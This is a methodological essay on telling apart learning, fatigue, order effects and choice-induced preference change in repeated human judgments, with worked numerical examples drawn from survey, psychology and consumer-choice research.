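In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen had people make sixteen choices between chicken breast fillets. The last eight questions repeated the first eight, so that early and late questions would not differ. Answers were less noisy the second time, mainly because the first choice was so noisy. The amount people would pay also rose significantly for two of the four attributes, so their tastes seem to have changed as well. However, the comparison can't separate practice at choosing from having seen those particular questions before.

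The results also depend on the statistical model. When Hess and colleagues assumed that everyone in the Atlanta samples had the same tastes, they found significant changes in scale in the second and third samples but not the first. When they allowed tastes to differ between people, they found significant changes only in the first sample. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, allow that learning and fatigue may change both tastes and noise, and examine how the results depend on accounting for hidden differences between people in both.

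These disputes matter little in practice for estimating the average tastes of a large group. Allowing for changes in scale lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel from 55.5 to 53.4 kroner among the Danish commuters, and made even less difference in most other samples. Randomizing the order helps explain this, because no attribute is then tied to the end of the survey, when respondents are tired.

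A single evaluator's stream gives far less information about noise. We would need about 150 comparable choices from her in each half of the stream to detect a fall from 73% to 62% at two standard errors. Even then, we would know only that the product of taste and scale had halved.

### When the right answer is known

If each item has a correct answer, the analyst can see directly whether performance gets worse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines how human accuracy changes during a session, in order to improve AI systems that decide when to hand a case to a human expert. It re-analyses CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat or truck. The data set records the order of the answers, and each session included ten attention checks.

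The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first hundred answers with their second hundred and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance would produce one or two drops that large, and a few more if some workers were less accurate. Chance can't explain the largest drops, and neither can harder images, because other workers remained accurate on the same images.

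One worker's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then collapsed. Another worker's accuracy fell to about 15% between images 100 and 120, then recovered completely. A third worker improved over the first few images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

These curves rule out a change of taste, since calling a dog a cat is a mistake whatever the worker likes, but they don't show what caused the changes in accuracy. The first worker's collapse looks more like giving up than gradually tiring, and Mou and colleagues describe it as disengagement. The third worker's curve fits learning followed by fatigue, but accuracy measures only their combined effect, so she may have been learning and tiring at once during the long flat stretch.

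Even when the correct answers are known, the choice of measure matters. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Fatigue could explain the drop by making radiologists worse at telling healthy cases from cancers. But they would also clear fewer healthy cases if they became quicker to suspect cancer, and would then catch more cancers too.

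Preference judgments have no correct answers to check against. If an evaluator picks essay A in the morning and essay B in the afternoon, she may be tired, she may have changed her mind, or she may have been indifferent all along. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed people the same menus repeatedly without feedback to find out whether people learn to choose more consistently or whether their choices already make sense once we allow for indifference.

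Growing consistency does not prove that judgment is improving. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) studied repeated choices between gambles, where the average payoff provides an outside benchmark. People increasingly agreed with their own earlier choices but did not move closer to the benchmark. They may have been learning what they liked or just forming a habit, and essays have no average payoff to use as a benchmark.

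An analyst can add a few questions with obvious answers. In Bradley and Daly's survey, one train service in the first pair was clearly better, and the estimated scale for that question was 3.4 times the scale for the next. Similar pairs throughout the stream would reveal someone who had started answering at random. They would not reveal subtler fatigue, because a tired person can still answer an easy question. Half of the 18 declining workers in CIFAR-10H passed the attention checks.

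### Breaks

Rest should relieve fatigue without erasing what someone has learned. In the example at the start, the evaluator's scores showed no trend because learning and fatigue cancelled out. If she takes a lunch break after ten essays and returns fully rested, fatigue no longer removes a point but learning still adds one, so her scores rise by one point. If she had neither learned nor tired, the break would not change her scores.

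The jump measures fatigue only under several assumptions. If lunch removes half her fatigue, the jump is half a point and understates both effects. If she forgets some of what she learned, the jump also shrinks. Lunch might also improve her mood, which would raise her scores even if she had not been tired. The essays before and after the break must be comparable, and she must not choose when to take the break. If she stops after a run of unusually harsh scores, her next scores will probably be higher with or without lunch.

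Vosshenrich and colleagues, whose results Mou and colleagues summarise, compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiologists in training with the final versions reviewed by senior staff, and found the expected pattern. The two versions became less similar over the working day and more similar again around midday, though this recovery was smaller towards the end of the week. Learning alone would not produce a daily decline followed by a partial recovery.

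The comparison is still indirect. Mou and colleagues point out that similarity between reports is not the same as diagnostic accuracy. That similarity also depends on how heavily reviewers edited, which may have varied with the time of day, and the mix of patients could have changed around midday. A stronger test would give breaks at random times to people reading the same cases.

### Response times and practice

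Response time is another clue, and software can record it without disturbing the evaluator. She may speed up because she has become skilled or because she has started to skim, so response time is hard to interpret alone. Combining it with a measure of the noise in her answers narrows the possibilities.

| | Less noisy answers | Noisier answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster** | Skill from practice | Skimming |
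| **Slower** | More care | Tiredness |

An analyst can place a worker in this table with some confidence when the photographs have known labels, as in CIFAR-10H, which also includes response times. For preferences, it is less clear which column applies, because weaker tastes look like noise. Close decisions also tend to take longer, so an evaluator who has grown indifferent may look tired on both measures. Learning and fatigue can also have offsetting effects on noise, as when practice and skimming both make an evaluator faster but her noise stays the same.

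A practice block lets most of the learning happen before the recorded answers begin. If noise then rises, fatigue becomes the likelier explanation. *Learning how to choose*, a study of how people value water quality, raises the concern that practice questions can bias later answers, because the prices and other features people see in them may become a reference point. To test for this, the researchers gave different practice questions to different groups.

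An evaluator's practice essays would have to be of ordinary quality, since a batch of very weak ones might make later essays look good. She would also need to rest before the real marking, or she would start it practised but already tired.

Giving evaluators practice and then rest can separate learning from fatigue. One group marks twenty practice essays, rests, and then marks the real pile. Another group starts the real pile fresh. If the rest is long enough, both groups are equally alert, and the difference between their first real scores comes from the practice. A third group could do a tiring, unrelated task, such as an hour of mental arithmetic, and then start marking without a rest. Its scores would reflect fatigue without practice at marking, provided that arithmetic tires people in the same way as marking. If evaluators are assigned to groups at random, comparing the groups' average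 scores gives separate estimates of the two effects. One evaluator can't supply all three comparisons, because she can't become a novice again after learning to mark essays.

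## Does giving an answer change later preferences or only reveal them?

Giving a single answer may change what an evaluator prefers, just as practice may. Suppose she gives essays B and C the same score, then has to choose one for a prize and picks B. A month later she scores both again and gives B the higher score. She may have talked herself into preferring B because she picked it. Or she may have liked it slightly more all along, and her first scores were too rough to show this.

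A past answer can predict later answers even if it changed nothing, because it is evidence about the person who gave it. This is Heckman's problem of separating state dependence from heterogeneity. It went largely unnoticed for about fifty years in one of psychology's best-known experiments.

### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in 1956. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they liked about equally, and then rate or rank the whole set again. Brehm found that the chosen item tends to rise and the rejected item to fall. Psychologists add the rise to the fall and call the total the spread. If two art prints both start at 7, and the chosen one rises to 7.5 while the other falls to 6.6, the spread is 0.9.

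Two theories explain the spread as an effect of choosing. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a close choice is uncomfortable because the rejected item had attractions and the chosen one had flaws, and people relieve the discomfort by adjusting how much they like each. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by observing what they have done, much as an onlooker would.

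Either way, the effect is a form of carryover that is specific to two items instead of shifting whatever judgment comes next. An evaluator who reads each essay only once could be strongly affected without her scores showing it.

### A spread without any change

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that people whose preferences never change can also produce a spread if their ratings are noisy and their choices depend at least partly on their preferences.

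Suppose an evaluator values essay A at 6 and essay B at 7, and these values never change. Her rating of an essay matches its true value half the time, is one point too high a quarter of the time, and is one point too low a quarter of the time. The two essays therefore sometimes get the same rating, either 6 or 7. When they do, the experimenter asks her to choose between them, and she chooses B, the essay she prefers, 80% of the time.

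When she rates them again, A gets 6 on average and B gets 7. The chosen essay is one point ahead 80% of the time and one point behind 20% of the time, so the average spread is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. An experimenter who expected no spread from stable preferences would conclude that choosing had changed her mind.

The same mistake can occur when the later answer is another choice. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, and use fruit to explain it. A child who likes an apple, a banana and a cherry about equally picks the apple over the banana, then chooses between the banana and the cherry. In the experiment, the children picked the item they had previously rejected 37% of the time. Children who were given the first item at random instead of choosing it picked the corresponding item 53% of the time.

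Children with fixed preferences who pick an apple over a banana should then pick the banana over a cherry about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%. There are six possible orders of preference among three fruits, and picking the apple over the banana rules out three of them if the child chooses consistently. Two of the remaining three put the cherry above the banana. The result therefore doesn't establish that rejecting the banana made it less attractive, although it seems to.

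The control groups in earlier studies didn't solve the problem. A common control group rated the items twice without choosing. Researchers compared this group with the choosers, but excluded the choosers who had picked the item they first ranked lower, about a quarter of the total. That exclusion removed people whose first ranking was probably wrong from the choosers but left similar people in the control group.

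Many studies also found a larger spread after hard choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and got the same pattern. An easy choice adds little information to the first ratings, so it produces hardly any artificial spread. The artificial spread also doesn't depend on remembering the choice, which weakens the evidence from people with amnesia.

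### Can the artefact go the other way?

Chen and Risen presented a proof that, under their assumptions, fixed preferences always produce a positive spread. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that the proof is wrong except when the first ratings are equal.

The evaluator with fixed values of 6 for A and 7 for B shows why. Suppose the experimenter instead picks out occasions when she first rated B two points above A. That gap is one point larger than the gap between her fixed values, so on average it will shrink to one point in the second rating. If she chooses B, which she does 80% of the time, the chosen essay's lead falls by one point. If she chooses A, its deficit shrinks by one point. The average spread is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. The proof depended on the second gap equaling the first on average, but extreme measurements tend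 to be followed by less extreme ones.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the free-choice experiment is flawed, but they think the old results most likely reflect a real effect that researchers often overestimated. If the artefact can be negative as well as positive, they argue, it can't easily explain why experiments with unequal first ratings kept finding positive spreads.

Direct measurement of the artefact weakens that argument. Chen and Risen used a standard version of the experiment, with items two ranks apart, and found the artefact to be positive and large.

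### Choosing last

Two studies tested this by changing the order of the tasks. In the first, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th before ranking the prints again, and the other half made the same choice after the second ranking. A choice can't affect an earlier ranking, so if the gap between the chosen and rejected prints widened in the second group, that must come from what the choice reveals about preferences. In the second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, which made the choice matter more.

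| | Spread when the choice came before the second ranking | Spread when it came after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks | 0.45 |
| Second study | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks | 1.00 |

The artefact accounts for about 80% of the usual spread in the first study and about half in the second. Neither difference in the last column is statistically significant, though the second comes close (p = 0.06). When Chen and Risen analysed the first study in the traditional way, which leaves out choosers who reversed their ranking, they found a significant effect.

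These results are weak evidence against a real effect, because the studies were small. Combining the two differences gives an estimate of about 0.8 ranks (standard error 0.4), which is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the artefact.

Psychologists' rate-rate-choose control works whether the artefact is positive or negative. In the numerical example, the evaluator's spread is 0.6 whether she chooses before or after the second rating. If choosing also raised her rating of the chosen essay by 0.2 and lowered the other by 0.2, the spread would be 1.0 when she chose before the second rating and 0.6 when she chose after it. Subtracting one from the other would give the true effect of choosing, 0.4.

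But the two choices must be equally noisy. Suppose the later choice matches her true preference only 70% of the time, perhaps because she is tired or a long time has passed. The spread in the control is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the subtraction overstates the effect of choosing by 0.2 points. Izuma and Murayama raise this objection to a study in which the control group chose three years after the first session. In Chen and Risen's first study, the two groups contradicted their earlier rankings about equally often, so there was no sign of this problem.

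### Choices that reveal nothing

Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but were actually shown a string of nonsense letters. Their choices couldn't reflect any preference between the destinations, yet they later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer openly made the choice, the ratings didn't change.

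Choice-blindness experiments secretly swap the options, so that people believe they chose the one they rejected. If they later prefer that option, their choice can't have merely revealed an existing preference for it, because they actually chose the other one. Johansson et al. (2013) present such a result as evidence that choices can affect future preferences.

Izuma and Murayama combined four comparisons from early studies that controlled for the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier review of uncorrected studies had found an effect of 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained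 it.

That is good evidence that choosing between similar items can change how people later rate them, but weaker evidence that cognitive dissonance is the reason. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no change in an experiment where people compared items directly. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* casts doubt on another classic finding used to support the theory, that people who write an essay against their own views then shift towards what they wrote.

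A rating also differs somewhat from a preference that guides choices. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing affects later choices when real money is at stake. They first offered people a choice between a target lottery and a second lottery, which they randomly made plainly better or plainly worse. Anyone who preferred more money to less would reject the target when the second lottery was better and pick it when the second was worse. This let them control the first choice without deceiving anyone.

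In a large preregistered online experiment, one group first chose between a target lottery and a plainly worse one, while another group chose between the same target and a plainly better one. Both groups then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. If choosing something makes it more attractive, people who had picked the target earlier should have picked it more often in this second choice, but the two groups picked it at almost identical rates. Contrast with the earlier alternative should also have made the target look better to the first group than to the second, so the lack of a difference is fairly convincing.

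It doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, though. Choosing an obviously better lottery is easy, whereas dissonance theory concerns choices that involve giving something up. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that their experiment doesn't settle whether those choices change preferences. Lotteries also state every prize and probability, so people have less room to reinterpret them than they do with art prints or essays.

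### Changing while choosing

Preferences may change while a person is deciding, before she answers. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in long streams of choices. Thirty people said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. They picked the snack they had priced higher in only 64% of the choices.

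Some pairs of snacks came up twice. People were more likely to choose the same snack both times if the two occasions were close together. If their preferences were fixed and the noise in their choices were independent, agreement would be equally likely however far apart the occasions were, so something about them was changing during the session.

Zylberberg and colleagues modelled the change by raising the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount after each choice and lowering the value of the rejected snack by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents, and the updated values predicted choices better than the original prices did.

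The 18 cents alone doesn't show that choosing changed anyone's preferences. If the original prices were poor measures of fixed preferences, an observer could improve her estimates by raising them for every snack a person chose and lowering them for every snack he rejected. The rule would then describe how the observer's estimates change while the person's preferences stay the same. The same difficulty arose with the urn evaluator and the steady evaluator.

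The fall in agreement over time shows that preferences aren't completely fixed, but it doesn't show that the act of choosing changes them. Zylberberg and colleagues attribute the changes to deliberation and to states of mind that outlast a single choice. For example, someone who sees French fries may realise that she wants something salty and favour other salty snacks for a while. Her choice of the fries reveals this state of mind but didn't cause it.

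### What selection alone allows

A general theory should identify which patterns of choice are compatible with selection alone. Economists have studied this question with random utility models, in which each person picks the option she likes best at the time, but tastes differ between people and can vary over time in ways the analyst doesn't observe. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki extended these models to sequences of choices in *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019). In the basic version, tastes may persist or fluctuate, but past choices don't change them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that the framework could also accommodate preferences that depend on past consumption, through habit or because a person learns more about something by consuming it.

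Suppose an office offers everyone tea or coffee on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Monday 60% take tea, and 80% of them take tea again on Tuesday. Of the 40% who took coffee, only 10% take tea on Tuesday. Tuesday's choices are strongly associated with Monday's, but selection alone can explain any such numbers. These would arise if 48% of people wanted tea both days, 36% wanted coffee both days, 12% wanted tea and then coffee, and 4% wanted coffee and then tea.

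Offering only tea on Monday to a randomly chosen group would test the theory. Overall, 52% of people took tea on Tuesday. If selection alone explained the difference between Monday's tea and coffee drinkers, 52% of the tea-only group would also take tea on Tuesday, because a restricted menu wouldn't alter what people want. If the whole difference came from what they drank on Monday, the figure would be 80%. A figure of 66% would mean that Monday's menu changed some people's choices on Tuesday, most likely by changing what they drank on Monday.

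If selection alone is at work, the options people turned down can have only a limited effect on their later choices. Suppose Monday's menu also includes juice, and removing it leaves the share taking tea at 60% because everyone who wanted juice switches to coffee. The tea drinkers must then be the same people with or without juice, so in the basic model their choices on Tuesday must also be the same.

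If their choices did differ, the tea itself couldn't be responsible, because they drank tea in both cases. Turning down juice must have affected their choices, as dissonance theory would suggest. So a habit formed by drinking tea would fail the first test but pass the second.

Both tests work only if Monday's menu is unrelated to people's tastes. If the office stops serving coffee because its staff prefer tea, a rise in tea drinking on Tuesday doesn't show that Monday's menu changed their preferences.

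### When something else moves the choice

Shops rarely vary what they offer at random, so most studies of brand loyalty have relied on statistical models. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) analysed purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Shoppers were more likely to buy a brand they had bought before, even when the model allowed tastes to vary very flexibly between households. They also concluded that temporary tastes lasting from one purchase to the next did not explain the pattern. It was consistent with loyalty created by past purchases, but not with the effort of searching for alternatives or with learning about quality.

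These records begin partway through each household's history, so the analyst has to make an assumption about its initial loyalty. A household that starts out loyal to one brand of margarine probably likes that brand. If the analyst treats that loyalty as unrelated to the household's tastes, some of the effect of those tastes is counted as an effect of loyalty, which is then overestimated. Assuming that the household starts with no loyalty leads to an underestimate instead.

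Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, estimated each household's likely starting point together with its tastes, assuming the market had already reached a steady state. For margarine, their estimate of loyalty fell between those from the two simpler methods, which could be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. They concluded that the 2010 study had understated loyalty by more than half. Even the lower of the two simpler estimates was above zero, which they took as evidence that loyalty exists.

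All of this still depends on a model of how households choose. A more direct test needs an event that makes people buy a different brand for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Seiler and Levine used hurricanes as that event in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*. Demand for bottled water surges before a hurricane and shops run out of some brands, so households buy others.

If buying a brand creates loyalty, these households should return to their usual brand only gradually. Suppose a household has a 90% chance of buying its usual brand if it bought that brand last time, and a 60% chance if it bought another. It normally buys the usual brand on about 86% of trips. After a shortage forces it to buy another brand, the chance of buying the usual one is 60% on the next trip, then 78%, then 83%. Without loyalty, the chance would be back to about 86% on the first trip.

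Seiler and Levine found that purchases returned immediately to their pre-hurricane trend, and they couldn't reject the hypothesis that past purchases had no effect on later ones. But when they applied the usual kind of model, which relies on changes in price over time, to data on bottled water, they estimated a positive effect.

This comparison is a serious problem for the usual method, because the two approaches disagree about the same kind of product. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi may still be right about margarine. Brands of water may taste too similar for anyone to grow attached to a new one, and a household that grabs whatever is left before a storm may not regard it as a choice. Seiler and Levine's test could also have missed a small effect. But it requires fewer assumptions, and until someone finds a comparable event for margarine or orange juice, the model-based estimates of loyalty deserve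 less confidence than their robustness checks suggest.

Shoppers usually consume the brand they buy, so hurricanes change both what people choose and what they experience. Car rentals can separate the two because customers sometimes receive a different car from the one they chose. *Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* proposes using these mismatches to distinguish state dependence from heterogeneity.

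Two customers both book a small car. One gets it, and the other gets a larger car because the small ones have run out. Their bookings give the same evidence about their tastes, so if the second customer is more likely to book a large car next time, the likely reason is that she drove one. The comparison fails if the company gives larger cars to customers who were already likely to trade up, such as those whose income or rental budget is rising.

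## What do repeated items add?

An analyst can test a stream for order effects by having the evaluator score the same essay again. Suppose an evaluator gives essays A, B and C scores of 6, 7 and 8, then rereads A. If her standard loosens by one point per essay, A now gets a 9. If her scores reflect only stable preference, A gets another 6, but she might also repeat the 6 because she remembers it.

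A repeated item helps because its value cancels out. In the notation of the additive equation, the difference between A's two scores is

y_4 − y_1 = [u(A) + p(4) + c(A, B, C) + e_4] − [u(A) + p(1) + e_1] = p(4) + c(A, B, C) + e_4 − e_1,

since p(1) is zero. Whatever A is worth, the difference contains only position, carryover and noise.

Even if the judge doesn't remember the first 6, a second 6 doesn't prove that the first three scores were free of order effects. In the contrast story, an item's score rises only when it follows a weaker item, so following C wouldn't raise A's score and A would get a 6 again. Repeating B instead of A would separate all three stories.

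| Story | Score if A comes fourth | Score if B comes fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 6 | 7 |
| Loosening standard | 9 | 9 |
| Contrast | 6 | 6.5 |

The half-point gap between preference and contrast is small compared with the noise. If each score has a standard deviation of one point, the analyst would need 32 such repeats for the gap to equal two standard errors.

### How much one repeat settles

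A repeat limits how much the analyst can move an amount h(t) from the position effect in place t to the value of the essay there. Essay A has only one value, so h(4) must equal h(1), which is zero. But h(2) and h(3) can still be anything. If A gets a 6 both times, B could still be worth 9 and C worth 7, as long as the evaluator's standard was back to normal by the fourth essay.

More repeats don't remove the problem entirely. A stream of T scores for N different essays has N unknown values and T − 1 unknown position effects, so there are always more unknowns than scores when there is more than one essay.

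To use repeats to separate the position effect from preference, the analyst must assume something about how that effect changes. If it follows a straight line, one repeat is enough. A second score of 9 for A then means that scores rise by one point per essay, so B and C must each be worth 6. If the effect can follow a curve, the analyst needs at least two repeats.

Rereading A can also change its score, because the evaluator may notice merits she missed or find its jokes less funny. If rereading alone adds a point, an analyst who attributes that point to a loosening standard will wrongly lower the scores of B and C, which the evaluator read only once. Varying the gap between readings can reveal this mistake, because a steady drift has three times as much effect after thirty essays as after ten, while the effect of rereading need not grow with the gap.

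### Why two occasions are not enough

Now suppose the evaluator scores the same 50 essays in January and again in February, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. Loosening her standard by the same amount for every essay would not affect the correlation, so something else must have changed the scores, either noise or real changes in her opinions of particular essays.

The sociologist David Heise showed how to divide the two in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969). Reliability is the share of the variation in her scores that comes from her opinions at the time, with noise making up the rest. Stability is the correlation between her opinions on one occasion and her opinions on another. If her scores are equally reliable both times, then

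correlation between scores = reliability × stability.

Two occasions therefore give one equation for two unknowns, reliability and stability. A correlation of 0.6 could come from a reliability of 0.6 and opinions that never change, from perfectly reliable scores and a stability of 0.6, or from values in between, such as a reliability of 0.75 and a stability of 0.8.

A third occasion breaks the tie because noise and real change behave differently over time. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the occasions are. Real change accumulates, so January and March should agree less than January and February. If R is the reliability and S_1 and S_2 are the stabilities over the two intervals, the three correlations are

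r_12 = R × S_1, r_23 = R × S_2, r_13 = R × S_1 × S_2.

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, R. If her scores correlate at 0.6 between neighbouring months and at 0.5 between January and March, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and the stability over each interval is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. So 28% of the variation in her scores is noise, and her opinions also change somewhat from month to month.

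This calculation rests on three assumptions. The noise on each occasion must be independent of the noise on the others. Her opinions in March must depend on those in January only through those in February. Her scores must also be equally reliable every time. If they aren't, the formula for R still gives the reliability of the February scores, but the two stabilities could be wrong.

*The Estimation of Measurement Error in Panel Data* (Wiley and Wiley, 1970) assumes instead that the variance of the noise is constant. Suppose the variance of the evaluator's scores is 2 in February and March but only 1.4 in January, when she bunched her scores together. The noise variance in February is 0.28 × 2 = 0.56. That is 40% of the January variance, so the January scores have a reliability of only 0.6. Dividing the January–February correlation of 0.6 by √(0.6 × 0.72) gives a stability of 0.91 instead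 of 0.83, so her opinions seem to have changed much less, even though the data are the same.

Three correlations are also only just enough to estimate three unknowns, so they can't test the assumptions unless they give an impossible answer, such as a stability above 1. A fourth occasion would provide six correlations for four unknowns, which would allow a test. Sampling error matters too. With 50 essays, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, and if the January–March correlation had been 0.4, the estimated reliability would have been 0.9.

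What counts as noise depends on the interval between repeats. A mood that affects a marker's grades for one afternoon counts as noise if she grades the items again a month later, but as part of her opinion if she grades them again that same afternoon.

A worse problem arises if she reads the essays in the same order every month. An essay that always gains a point by following a weak one will gain it every time. Because repetition only separates effects that last from those that don't, the method will count that point as part of her reliable and stable opinion.

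### Memory of earlier answers

This assumes that the evaluator judges each essay afresh. If she remembers giving essay A a 6, she may write 6 again to save effort or to seem consistent. The match is then weak evidence about her preference or about whether her standard has drifted.

Memory also distorts the three-occasion method. Suppose she remembers some of last month's scores but none from two months ago. This raises the correlation between neighbouring months from 0.6 to 0.67 but leaves the correlation between January and March at 0.5. The estimated reliability then rises from 0.72 to 0.90 and the estimated stability falls from 0.83 to 0.75, so the method overstates both her precision and how much her opinions change.

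The rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell how much memory contributed. Suppose 85% of repeat answers match the first ones. If nobody remembered their first answers, fresh judgments agree 85% of the time. If people copied half of their repeat answers from memory, fresh judgments agree only 70% of the time, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

Survey researchers have therefore run experiments on recall itself, for example in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) and *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and colleagues, 2023). More people can state their earlier answer than remember it, because someone with a settled view can work out what she said. If 70% of people state their earlier answer correctly, and those who have forgotten it still get it right half the time, then only 40% really remember it, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

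Waiting longer before repeating an item weakens people's memory of their first answer but gives their opinions more time to change. No delay is right for every task, since someone may remember her judgment of a striking essay for months but forget her judgment of a dull one within minutes. Placing repeats among many similar items also makes earlier answers harder to recall, as does changing an item's appearance, though the person may then see it as a different item.

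### Comparisons that form a cycle

With pairwise judgments, an analyst can measure one kind of order effect without asking the same question twice. The evaluator now sees two essays at a time and picks the better one, but she may favour whichever she reads first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, work out when this bias is identified. They study AI language models that act as judges, but their algebra applies to any judge for whom

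log-odds of choosing the first essay = its value − the other essay's value + bias.

Take essays i, j and k, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a bias of 0.3.

| Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| i | j | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| j | k | 0.5 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| k | i | 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7 |

Each essay comes first once and second once, so the essays' values cancel when we add the three rows. The sum is 0.9, which is three times the bias, so the bias is 0.3. Subtracting it from each row gives the gaps between the essays.

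The last row is essential because an unbiased judge who values the essays at 1.6, 0.8 and 0 would have the same log-odds in the first two rows.

In general, whether the bias can be identified depends on cycles, which are chains of comparisons that return to their starting essay. Each step from one essay to the next counts as 1 if the essay you are leaving came first in its pair and −1 if it came second. Cai and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons link all the essays, the bias is identified exactly when some cycle has a nonzero total. A triangle always has a nonzero total, because three terms that are each 1 or −1 can't sum to zero. A cycle of four can total zero. If i and k always come first and j and l always come second, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a bias towards the first essay looks the same as i and k being better essays.

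The shortest cycle is a single pair shown in both orders. In the example, the log-odds of choosing i over j are 0.8 when i comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. Half their sum, 0.5, is the gap in value, and half their difference, 0.3, is the bias.

Cai and colleagues show that averaging the two probabilities instead, as many researchers would, gives the same winner but pulls the result towards an even split. With a bias of 2, the judge would choose i 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. Based on the gap in value alone, the judge would choose i 62% of the time.

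A person who judges the three pairs in a triangle of essays never sees the same pair twice, so she has no earlier answer to copy, although she may remember the essays. But log-odds are calculated from probabilities, and one answer per pair is far too little data to estimate those probabilities.

A single evaluator can avoid this problem by judging many triangles of different essays. In some triangles she will pick the first essay all three times, and in others the second essay all three times. Either way, her choices form a cycle. If her answers are independent, the first pattern is exp(3 × bias) times as likely as the second in every triangle, because the essays' values cancel just as each person's own tendency does in the conditional logit test. With a bias of 0.3, it is about 2.5 times as likely. In the triangle above, she would pick the first essay throughout 16% of the time and the second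 throughout 6% of the time, so about a fifth of such triangles would be informative.

A judge's tastes can also be circular without any bias. She might prefer i to j for its argument, j to k for its style and k to i for its brevity, which would raise the sum in the table. Showing all three pairs again in reverse order would distinguish circular taste from bias, because bias would push the new sum in the same direction as before and circular taste would push it in the opposite direction. But this repeats pairs, so she might remember her earlier answers.

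The method also assumes that the bias stays constant, so it can't account for an evaluator who picks the first essay more often as she tires. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, with the options shown in both orders. But their model of human comparisons has no order term, so any bias people have towards the first option would end up in their estimated preferences.

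### How often people repeat themselves

Three recent studies of human judgments about AI or scientific writing repeated some items. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI-written answers from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs again, with the answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

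In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers read 1,000 sentences containing the phrase "rather than" and label each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure. The sentences came in two batches, and in each batch 40 early sentences appeared again later among the others, not marked as repeats.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot answers to their own questions, one that used personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

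| Study | Delay | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, overall similarity | At least 12 items | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Qiu and colleagues, similarity of form | At least 12 items | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Qiu and colleagues, similarity of meaning | At least 12 items | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues, first annotator | Later in the batch | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues, second annotator | Later in the batch | 67 of 80 (84%) |
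| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Three days | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The three-day figure is among the lowest, but the tasks are too different for this to be good evidence of fading memory. Giving exactly the same score out of five is harder than picking the same side, and every repeat in the similarity study was within one point of the original. That study's repeats were also the most likely to benefit from memory, since the two ratings might be only a dozen items apart.

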